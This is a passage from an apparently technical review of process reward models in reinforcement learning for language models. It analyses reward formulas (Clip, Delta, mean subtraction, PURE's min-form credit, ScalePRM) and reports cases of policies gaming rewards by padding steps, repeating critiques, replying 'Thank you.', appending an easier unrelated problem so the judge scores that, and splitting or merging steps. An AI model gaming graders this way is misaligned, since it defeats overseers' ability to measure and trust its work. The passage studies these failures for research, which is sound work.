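| Raw scores | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Clip, $\eta$ = 0.8 | 0, −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.3, −0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both methods stopped the collapse, but the process reward then added little to accuracy on MATH problems. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with Clip followed by Delta, which was 0.9 points above training on correctness alone. Gao and colleagues repeated that comparison on five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the combined method changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, the gains across all six were between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

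Neither method always discourages needless steps. Under Clip, a filler step that scores above the threshold receives no penalty. Under Delta, the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's own score plus the correctness reward, and PPO judges the step by this sum. A policy therefore gains 0.25 by writing a safe but useless step that scores 0.95 instead of a useful one that would score 0.70. If a correct answer earns 5 points, this gain offsets a drop of up to 5 percentage points in the chance of solving the problem.

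### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding an extra reward to help a policy learn. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it never changes which policies are best. *TACO* (2026), which applies the idea to models that use tools, sets out the result. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

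$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards, usually 1 for language models. The potential at the end of a response must be 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the intermediate potentials cancel and the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the problem before the policy has written anything. That amount is the same for every response to the problem, so it cannot make one response better than another.

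Delta's terms cancel in a similar way when summed, but they leave the score of the first step, which the policy generates. Two equally correct responses can therefore have different totals.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two shaping methods to remove this difference. The simpler one, a version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the response's mean step score from each step:

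$$r_k = s_k - \bar{s}$$

In the four-step example the mean is 0.8, so the rewards become +0.1, −0.2, 0 and +0.1. These sum to zero, as they do for any response, so they can move credit from the weak second step to the stronger ones without changing the response's total reward, which is the correctness reward. Adding three more copies of the first step raises the mean to 0.84 and leaves the sum at zero.

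An earlier paper from the same group, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), proved that every valid GRM reward is equivalent to some potential-based reward. One variant in that paper adds bonuses along the way and subtracts their total at the end. Subtracting the mean instead spreads that deduction over the whole response.

The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes scores only where the process reward would put responses in the wrong order. If a wrong response has enough process reward to match or beat the best correct response, ADOPS deducts just enough to keep it below. If a correct response has collected less process reward than the best policy would, ADOPS adds the difference. Earlier versions needed a critic, but Forbes and colleagues avoid this by comparing the process and correctness totals of finished responses. ADOPS still needs to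 know the highest process total available, which in training would have to come from the responses the policy has produced so far.

### The test on labelled responses

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 responses to 5,750 prompts from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam-style questions in many subjects. Each line of reasoning has a label of 1 if it is good and −1 if it is poor. For each prompt, they added each response's process and correctness rewards and checked which responses scored highest.

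| Process reward | Correct, top-scoring | Correct, not top-scoring | Wrong, top-scoring | Wrong, not top-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtraction | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With raw process scores, 44.8% of all responses were correct but did not score highest for their prompt, and 3.2% were wrong but scored highest. The 44.8% overstates the problem because it includes correct responses that scored below other correct ones. With about 15 responses per prompt, most cannot score highest unless there are ties. The wrong responses made up 30% of the top-scoring ones, which is a more serious problem than the 3.2% suggests.

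Delta almost eliminated correct responses that missed the top score, but raised the share of wrong responses with the top score to 13.5%. Because Delta produces many ties, these wrong responses make up 21% of its top-scoring responses, a lower share than with raw scores. The result depends on how much a correct answer is worth. Forbes and colleagues gave it 1 point, so under Delta a wrong response with a good first line totals 1, while a correct response with a poor first line totals 0. In the 2024 experiment, a correct answer was worth 5 and step scores ran from 0 to 1, so no wrong response could have outscored a correct one under Delta. Some of the 13.5% may also come from prompts with no correct response in the dataset.

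The zeros for mean subtraction follow from its definition, because if the process rewards always sum to zero, ranking responses by total reward is the same as ranking them by correctness. Training may not reach the best policy even when a method preserves it. The paper is a short extended abstract that analyses a dataset and reports no training run, so it does not show whether either method produces a better model.

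If a training method gives a whole response one advantage based on the total reward, as ordinary GRPO does, mean subtraction removes the process reward. The process reward has an effect only if training credits steps separately, for example by adding up the rewards from each step onwards. Those partial sums are not generally zero, and padding can still raise them. In the four-step example, the third and fourth steps together earn 0.1. If the policy appends three more steps that score 0.9, the mean rises to 0.84 and the rewards from the third step onwards add up to 0.19. Adding more steps of that quality can never raise this sum above 0.3.

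This happens because the mean depends on steps that the policy has not yet written. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee for an earlier method in this family holds only if each step's reward does not depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues dropped one such condition and proved that the best policy for complete responses stays the same. *TACO* treats the theorem as an argument for its design, not as a guarantee about the trained model, because it applies the shaping reward under GRPO's normalisation and only approximates the true potential.

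### A shaping formula in actual training

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, did train models with a reward derived from potential-based shaping. Their reward model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ makes the first fatal error, given that all earlier steps were sound. The potential is the logarithm of the probability that no such error has occurred so far, which gives step $t$ the reward

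$$r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$$

A step with a 2% chance of error gets a reward of −0.02, and one with a 50% chance gets −0.69. No step can get more than zero, so repeating correct steps never increases the total reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step rewards alone and compared their method with an ordinary PRM and with one that learns to rank steps. With both alternatives, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The policy wrote very long responses and repeated itself almost constantly. In one example, it made an error in the last calculation of an arithmetic sequence problem, started again, and then wrote the same heading over and over.

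Zhang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of two-word or three-word sequences in a response that were repeats, whichever was larger. This share came close to 1 under both alternatives but not under their method. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 77.8% with their reward, 76.2% with correctness alone, 72.0% with the ranking PRM and 71.6% with the ordinary PRM.

The 1999 theorem does not explain this success, because it requires the potential to be zero at the end of the response. Here, the step rewards instead add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole response is sound. These runs had no correctness reward, so the policy could learn only from that estimate.

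Making every step reward negative is not enough either. When Zhang and colleagues did this by taking the logarithm of the two other models' scores, the responses became very short instead of very long, and accuracy was 71.4% in both cases. If every step lowers the total reward, a policy can raise the total by writing fewer steps. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of their own reward with positive step scores, $1 - h(t)$, also led to short responses and 71.4% accuracy.

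### A reward model that repeated its critiques

In the cases so far, repetition raised the total reward because the rewards for separate steps accumulated. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports repetition in a setting where rewards could not accumulate this way. The policy was itself a reward model that read two responses to a prompt, wrote critiques of them and chose the one it judged better. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. In the paper's tests, 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from leading models.

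Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that resembled those written by people:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is correct} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A separate language model compares the main points in the two sets of critiques and computes an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that match a human one) and recall (the share of human points that the model found). $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the F1 score exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For prompts without human critiques, another model predicts the process reward.

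The process reward helped at first. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it chose correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% without it. With longer training, however, the policy began to repeat the same critique. Its responses became excessively long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

The cap on the reward did not prevent this, because repetition inflated the scorer's rating rather than earning a separate reward each time. Wang and colleagues do not explain exactly how, but a scorer that counts duplicates would have this effect. Suppose the human critique makes two points and the model makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so the F1 score is 0.4 and the model earns no process reward. If it repeats the matching point four more times, five of its seven points match, the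 F1 score rises to 0.59 and it earns the full process reward without finding anything new.

They responded by telling the scoring model to check first whether the critiques repeat the same argument. An earlier version had scored only recall, and the policy had learned to write too many critiques because this gave it more chances to match human points. The F1 score discourages that, since irrelevant points lower precision, but it did not stop the repetition.

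### Penalties for loops

Developers can also penalise repetition directly. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trained a medical model, added such a penalty after the policy began repeating phrases to collect a reward for longer responses. The penalty applies once the share of repeated three-word sequences passes a threshold. This takes little compute and needs no second model, but it catches only repeated wording. It would miss the 2024 policy's steps "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which are equally empty but share no words.

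Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a language model to detect loops. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, and a 32-billion-parameter judge checked each response for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A correct final answer brought the reward to 1. They say that policies often try to "farm" partial credit for milestones by repeating early steps. A response that did not reach the correct answer lost 0.3 if the judge found circular reasoning, and any response without a properly marked final answer lost 0.5. The reward could not fall below zero, so a response that looped after the first three milestones, worth 0.20 together, earned nothing.

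The share of correct answers rose from 3.9% to 92.2% with this reward, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer counted. The experiment doesn't show how much the loop penalty contributed, because each milestone was rewarded only once, so repeating it would have earned nothing even without the penalty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes this advantage of one-time bonuses over rewards for every step, which can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task, but adds that even a one-time bonus can change which attempts score best. Clay and colleagues used only one problem, so they could write its milestones by hand, which is impractical for a training set of thousands.

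## Summing step scores or taking the lowest: the PURE experiments

A model can raise its reward by writing useless steps when training adds up the step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this summation is the main cause of gaming when a PRM supplies the reward. Their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), rates a response by its lowest step score instead.

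### How each method credits a step

Reinforcement learning normally values a step by its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the response. If $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$ and the response has $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount, here 1. This is sum-form credit. Min-form credit first finds the worst step, $w$, and then sets

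$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score. Later steps get zero because they did not affect the minimum.

Suppose a response has four steps and the third is wrong:

| Step | PRM score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
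| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With sum-form credit, even the wrong step has a positive return, because the good score after it outweighs its own negative score. Training therefore encourages the error, unless the other responses in the group do better on average. Min-form credit discourages the error, but it also discourages the two good steps before it. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the earlier steps led the policy to the point where it made the mistake. An outcome reward also discourages every step of a wrong response.

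The minimum comes from how researchers use PRMs after training. When choosing the best of several finished solutions, they often rank each by its lowest step score, since one error can ruin a solution. Some multiply the scores instead. In a blog post that preceded the paper, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they rejected the product because it cannot handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long responses. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the lowest-score idea to training the PRM itself, which learns from final answers alone which step is wrong. The resulting PRM is still less accurate than PRMs trained on human step labels.

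PURE implements the minimum by changing the scores before training adds them up:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight, and the weights in a response add up to 1. The lowest score gets the largest weight, and the temperature $T$ controls how much larger it is. The main experiments use $T = 0.1$, which turns the four scores above into almost exactly 0, 0, −0.5 and 0. Ordinary summation then gives the min-form returns. At $T = 1$, the weights are 0.13, 0.15, 0.54 and 0.18, and the returns are 0.08, −0.04, −0.16 and 0.11, which approximate the min-form returns poorly.

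Because the weights add up to 1, the total process reward is a weighted average of the step scores. It cannot exceed the highest score, no matter how long the response is, so this method limits the reward for padding, as Clip and Delta do.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with errors. Sum-form credit gives the planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps have negative returns, including two that the PRM scored at 0.90 and 0.70. Training on many such responses teaches the policy to plan and to avoid calculating.

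With min-form credit, all nine returns in the illustration are negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest. But the illustration uses $T = 1$. At $T = 0.1$, the same scores give each of the first five steps a return of about −0.66, so the sound plan is penalized as much as the first error. Min-form credit is therefore less precise in practice than in the illustration.

### The training runs

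Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. When they used it to pick the best of 1,024 finished solutions from another model, 62.6% of the picks on MATH problems were correct, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

They then trained three policies, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight responses per problem. Each policy trained with three kinds of reward:

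- process reward only
- verifiable reward only
- process reward on every problem, plus verifiable reward on the tenth of the problems (about 800) for which training used the known answer.

PURE computes advantages by subtracting a baseline based on the other responses in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which magnifies small differences in process reward when every response in the group is correct. PURE also tested a version of GRPO that normalises the two rewards separately, as GDPO later did, and it performed about as well for the first 150 training steps.

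On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sum-form training collapsed at step 25, both with process reward alone and with the mixture. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. In the team's training records, *Logs of PURE*, the process reward had risen by step 300 while the share of correct answers approached zero.

Min-form training with process reward alone lasted much longer. Its best checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% for verifiable reward alone. But from step 270 the policy gamed the PRM, and its process reward rose while its correctness fell sharply. This happened in all the process-only experiments, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that gaming is inevitable when a PRM is the only source of reward. Training with the mixture remained stable for all 500 steps. Training with process rewards needed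 only about 30% as many steps as verifiable reward alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems, although this comparison leaves out the PRM's compute.

The logs also contain a result that weakens the case against summation. When the team supplied known answers for all 8,000 problems, sum-form training was stable too, and the model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for min-form training with the same number of answers. The choice between summing and taking the minimum therefore made little difference when every problem had a known answer, although it mattered greatly when known answers were scarce or absent.

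### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of gaming, each with a different cause. Under sum-form credit, the policy learned to plan without solving. One problem asks for the sum of three fractions whose denominators are cos² 10°, sin² 20° and sin² 40°. The response has seven numbered steps with headings such as "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value". The steps list identities that might help, but the policy never substitutes the angles or gives an answer. The PRM scores such steps highly, and summing the scores widens the gap between them and real calculations, which may contain errors.

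Summation cannot be the only cause of this behaviour. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) found similar behaviour without summation. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. Each response had many turns, with one action per turn. A second model scored every turn, and this process reward had a weight of 0.5 alongside a reward for the finished edit. As training went on, the process reward kept rising while the policy reasoned at excessive length, made redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks.

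In that experiment, a turn's process advantage depended only on how its score compared with the scores for the same turn in other responses, not on any later scores. Every task also had an outcome reward, which shows that rewarding known outcomes does not always stop a model from gaming a process reward.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The final model scored 0.447 on average, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone. With a fixed weight, the model did worse than outcome-only training on three of the four types of task. The process reward helped the policy learn to inspect the footage and use its tools early on, but was harmful later.

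### Writing everything as one step

Another policy learned to put its whole response into a single step. PURE treats a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. The PRM could then give only one score to the entire solution instead of scoring each step.

In the published example, the problem is to find the length of the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The policy gave the triangle coordinates that contradict these lengths and answered $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, instead of the correct 30. The whole calculation, including the error, counted as one step.

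The cause was the baseline. In this version of the method, training subtracted the other responses' average process reward per step, once for every step. Suppose each of the other responses has six steps and a total process reward of 0.6, or 0.1 per step. A new six-step response with the same total gets $0.6 - 6 \times 0.1 = 0$ for its first step, while a one-step response with that total gets $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Training therefore favours the response with fewer steps, even though both have the same total process reward.

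Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum allowed response length, so the amount subtracted no longer depends on how many steps a response has.

### Empty and irrelevant replies

The most common form of gaming under process reward alone was not attempting the problem. The policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. These replies received high process rewards because the PRM's input is only the problem and the text up to the step being scored. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and the input does not show whether a solution follows.

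Min-form credit probably strengthens the incentive to write very little, because each extra step could lower the minimum. If each step of a real attempt has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution avoids low scores only 35% of the time. A single harmless line is much less likely to get a low score. Replacing the sum with the minimum removes the reward for writing too much, but it may also encourage responses that are too short.

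PURE's remedy is the verifiable reward, since an empty reply never matches the known answer. Cheng and colleagues also suggest generative PRMs, which might detect that a reply is irrelevant, but did not test any.

### A collapse caused by repetitive "correct" responses

Known answers did not prevent every failure. In one run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the mixture but doubled the process rewards. Training went well for 360 steps, but rewards and accuracy dropped sharply at step 365.

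Before the collapse, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm. At step 361, for the first time, some responses that the answer checker marked correct were highly repetitive or hit the length limit. The checker only compares the answer with the known one, so these responses earned full verifiable reward. Cheng and colleagues call them pseudo-positive samples and blame them for the collapse. Each training step updated the policy once, so the damage took no more than five updates.

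The PRM did not detect the repetition either. PRM800K contains no examples of it, and a repeated correct statement is still correct. The two rewards share this weakness, so adding them together does not remove it.

Cheng and colleagues then tried giving these responses a verifiable reward of 0, but this helped little. They detected repetition by looking for long matching passages within a response, and the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which this method didn't detect. Their explanation, that repetitive "correct" responses caused the collapse, fits the timing. But since the remedy failed, these responses may instead have been an early symptom of a policy that was already breaking down.

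### How much the known answers add

The mixture produced the best model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an average of 53.3% on five benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23). Verifiable reward alone averaged 48.3%, even though it used ten times as many known answers.

Most of that five-point difference comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixture scored 82.5% there and verifiable reward alone scored 60.0%, a gap of nine problems. The table shows the averages with and without this benchmark:

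| Policy and benchmarks | Verifiable reward only | Process reward only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all five | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without AMC23 | 45.3% | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all five | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without AMC23 | 41.0% | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, all five | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, without AMC23 | 37.0% | 37.9% | 40.4% |

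Without AMC23, the mixture's advantage almost disappears on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that produced the headline result, but it is still about 3.5 points on the other two models. The evidence that the mixture helps is therefore stronger for the two models that get less attention in the paper.

The logs contain another reason to distrust the 82.5%. AMC23 accuracy was 65.0%, 82.5% and 72.5% with known answers for 80, 800 and 8,000 problems respectively. Chance probably played a large part in the four-problem drop from 800 to 8,000, since ten times as many known answers are unlikely to make the model worse. Without AMC23, the three averages are 44.1%, 46.0% and 45.5%, so increasing the number of answers from 800 to 8,000 made little difference.

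The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. Cheng and colleagues saved one every 50 steps, so a 500-step run has ten to choose from. Picking the best tends to overstate accuracy, especially on a small benchmark where scores vary a lot. When training uses process reward alone, it also hides the later collapse, which a developer without known answers might not notice in time.

Zhang and colleagues compared PURE with their own reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a different set of training problems. PURE scored 70.0% on AMC23 both with and without known answers. On the other four benchmarks, it averaged 46.8% with known answers and 42.5% without them, while verifiable reward alone averaged 45.7%. The mixture's advantage over verifiable reward was again small, at about one point.

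The choice of temperature has weaker support. On Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports an average across five benchmarks of 45.6% at $T = 0.1$ and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. It labels all three as runs with the mixture, but the five scores at 0.1 are identical to those it reports elsewhere for process reward alone. One of the two labels may be wrong. If it is the one in the temperature comparison, that comparison mixes different rewards.

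### Repeat runs with other reward models

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used the PURE code with min-form credit and two PRMs of their own. They trained both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the solutions in PRM800K, one with the human labels and the other without labels, using the probabilities that the original language model assigned to each step being right or wrong. They ran each combination of policy and reward three times.

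With the labelled PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, compared with 270 in the original experiment. Qwen2.5-7B began to give empty or nonsensical replies around step 30. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Cheng and colleagues halved it when training on process reward alone, while Gadetsky and colleagues kept it the same for all rewards.

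Having known answers for 10% of the problems worked in the original experiments, but it does not reliably prevent gaming. In one of the three Qwen2.5-7B runs with the labelled PRM and known answers, training failed before the first checkpoint at step 50. At least one Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run with this mixture also failed before the end.

Training with the unlabelled PRM went better. Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on its scores alone with no signs of gaming, which contradicts the claim that gaming is inevitable without known answers. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 54.3% on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, compared with 52.6% for verifiable reward alone and 54.1% for the mixture. The runs lasted 532 steps, so gaming might have appeared with longer training. Gaming did appear with Qwen2.5-7B at around step 100, when the policy began to write one sensible opening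 step and stop.

The unlabelled PRM was harder to game even though it is worse at finding errors than the best PRMs trained on labels. It averages about 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can locate the first wrong step, compared with 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why it was robust. A PRM's accuracy on existing solutions is evidently a poor guide to how it will behave once a policy trains against it. Min-form credit also does not make up for a PRM that gives high scores to empty replies.

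## Splitting and merging steps: the ScalePRM experiments

When training scores a response step by step, the policy decides where each step begins and ends. One of the PURE policies exploited this by leaving out blank lines, so its whole solution counted as one step. *SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy can also cut its solution into needlessly small steps. Which of the two a policy learns depends on the reward formula.

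The team, from Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, renamed its method ScalePRM in a later revision of the paper. The team trained one policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same generative PRM under four reward formulas, none of which uses known answers.

### How the PRM learned to judge steps

The PRM is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, trained to judge steps using another model's judgements. The same model, before this training, wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then checked every solution 16 times without seeing the known answer, and marked each step as correct or incorrect. Rahman and colleagues took the majority judgement for each step and kept one written check per solution that agreed with the majority on every step. This produced about 63,000 training examples.

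They trained three versions of the judge. The first explains its reasoning before judging each step, then gives a final verdict on the answer. The second gives the step judgements and the verdict without reasoning, and the third gives only the verdict. The four formulas use the first version.

The policy first learned to put tags around each step and its final answer by imitating 113,000 solutions by a larger model. It then trained with GRPO on 17,000 other problems, with 16 responses per problem, each limited to 2,048 tokens.

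### Reward for the final verdict only

The simplest formula is

$$r = F\,y$$

where $y$ is 1 if the PRM's final verdict is that the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $F$ is 1 if the response follows the format rules and 0 if it breaks them. The rules require exactly one tagged answer and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer. The step judgements therefore matter only through their influence on the verdict.

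The format rules exist because training failed without them. Both judges that check steps were giving a reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps. With the verdict-only judge, training went smoothly until training step 400 and then collapsed. In all three cases, accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell to near zero.

The policy had learned to append a different problem that it could solve. One training problem describes a woman who walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, and asks how many minutes this takes at a certain speed. The correct answer is 204, but the policy calculated a walking speed of 2.5 kilometres per hour and gave that as its answer. It then multiplied a small, unrelated matrix by −1/2 and repeated the calculation. The PRM scored the matrix problem instead of the walking problem and awarded 1.0.

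Verdict-only training was stable with the format rules, but these rules check only the form of the response. They do not help the PRM detect that a solution belongs to another problem. A policy that put the easy problem inside the one permitted answer would satisfy all of them. The PURE policies that replied "Thank you." exploited a similar weakness.

### Adding the share of correct steps

Another formula adds the step judgements to the reward directly. If the PRM marks $k$ of a response's $n$ steps as correct, then

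$$r = F\left(0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y\right)$$

Under this formula, the reward and the average number of steps both rose steadily during training. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, the policy must add up all the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It reached the correct answer, 70, in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. The later response uses nine steps to convert the two numbers to base 10, while the earlier one used two. Two of the nine only state that 17 and 97 are numbers in base $b$.

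Splitting steps raises the reward only when some step is wrong. If every step is correct, the share of correct steps is 1 however many there are. The 39-step response wrongly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and discards it later. One wrong step in 39 gives a share of 0.974, while one in 19 gives 0.947. The share is multiplied by 0.4, so the rewards differ by only about 0.011.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make this difference much larger. Suppose all 16 responses in a group get the same verdict, and each has one wrong step. If eight of them have 39 steps and eight have 19, the longer ones get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. If instead half the responses of each length get a favourable verdict, the extra steps add only about 0.04 to the advantage. The incentive to split is therefore strongest on problems that the policy always solves or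 always fails.

Splitting steps can also raise the reward more when the response is wrong. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a sample of 3,000 wrong responses, on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. Suppose a response has four correct steps followed by eight wrong ones. If the policy splits each correct step in two, the share of correct steps rises from 4/12 to 8/16. This adds 0.067 to the reward, about six times as much as in the earlier example, without fixing any of the wrong steps.

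Unlike a sum of step scores, the share cannot exceed 1, and each further split adds less than the one before. The policy still split steps, and this formula produced the least accurate model of the four.

### Keeping the advantage where step and verdict agree

To avoid discouraging the correct steps of a failed response or encouraging the wrong steps of a successful one, Rahman and colleagues calculate the advantage $A$ from the verdict-only reward and then remove it from steps where it points the wrong way:

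$$A_j = \begin{cases} A & \text{if } A \ge 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is correct} \\ A & \text{if } A < 0 \text{ and step } j \text{ is incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the PRM marks only the third of four steps as incorrect:

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (incorrect) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable verdict, $A = +1$ | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Unfavourable verdict, $A = -1$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

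The policy again wrote more and more steps, even though no term in this formula depends on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as incorrect. They argue that nearly all steps then keep their advantages, so the method no longer selects among them.

That is true of responses with a favourable verdict, but the effect reverses in responses with an unfavourable one, because steps the PRM marks as correct lose their negative advantage. If the PRM finds one error in a 20-step response, a favourable verdict reinforces 19 steps and an unfavourable one discourages only one. A long solution can then receive almost the full reward for success and only a small penalty for failure. This would explain why the number of steps grew, although the published experiments do not test this explanation.

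### Dividing by the number of steps

The remaining formula comes from *RL Tango* (2025), a method that trains the policy and its judge together. Each step of a $K$-step response earns $c_j/K$, where $c_j$ is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one. The division is meant to keep the policy from favouring any particular number of steps. Rahman and colleagues combine these step rewards with the verdict:

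$$A_k = 0.8\,A_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\sum_{j=k}^{K}\frac{c_j/K - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step rewards across all steps in the group. The sum runs from the current step to the end of the response.

With this formula, the policy learned to put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns 1/1, while several steps each earn a smaller reward. That explanation is incomplete, because four correct steps earn 1/4 each, which also adds up to 1.

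The incentive comes from subtracting the mean once for every step. Suppose a group has two fully correct responses, one written as a single step and the other as four. The single step gets a reward of 1 and each of the four steps gets 0.25, so the mean step reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Response | Normalised step rewards | Sum from each step to the end |
|---|---|---|
| One step | +2.0 | +2.0 |
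| Four steps | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −2.0, −1.5, −1.0, −0.5 |

Both responses have the same verdict, so $A_{\text{verdict}}$ is zero and the step rewards alone determine the update. Training encourages the one-step response and discourages the other, though both are entirely correct. PURE's original baseline had the same fault. Normalising each response's total step reward would remove the fault in this example, because both totals are 1.

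The PRM further increased the incentive to merge steps. When it received a solution in one pair of tags, it tried to divide the text into steps itself and usually marked the first part as correct. The training program expected only one judgement, so that first mark could determine the whole step reward, and a solution that began correctly but contained a later error could receive the full amount.

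In the *RL Tango* experiments, the same policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with this formula, compared with 37.0% for GRPO on known answers alone. The step-level part of the advantage had a weight of 0.1, which fell to 0.001 during training to reduce the risk of gaming. Known answers supplied the rest of the advantage, and the judge kept learning alongside the policy. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.2, a verdict instead of known answers, and a PRM that did not change. Their experiment does not show which of these differences led to the merging.

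*ExpRL* (2026) offers another explanation for merged steps. After training with process rewards, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote many responses with only one step marker or none. The paper attributes this mainly to length clipping, a restriction on long responses, because the number of steps still varied in a run without it. That run, however, also used a different version of the model.

The 2,048-token length limit cannot by itself explain the merging of steps in the ScalePRM experiments, because it applied to all four formulas and two of them led the policy to write more steps.

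### Step penalties and other remedies

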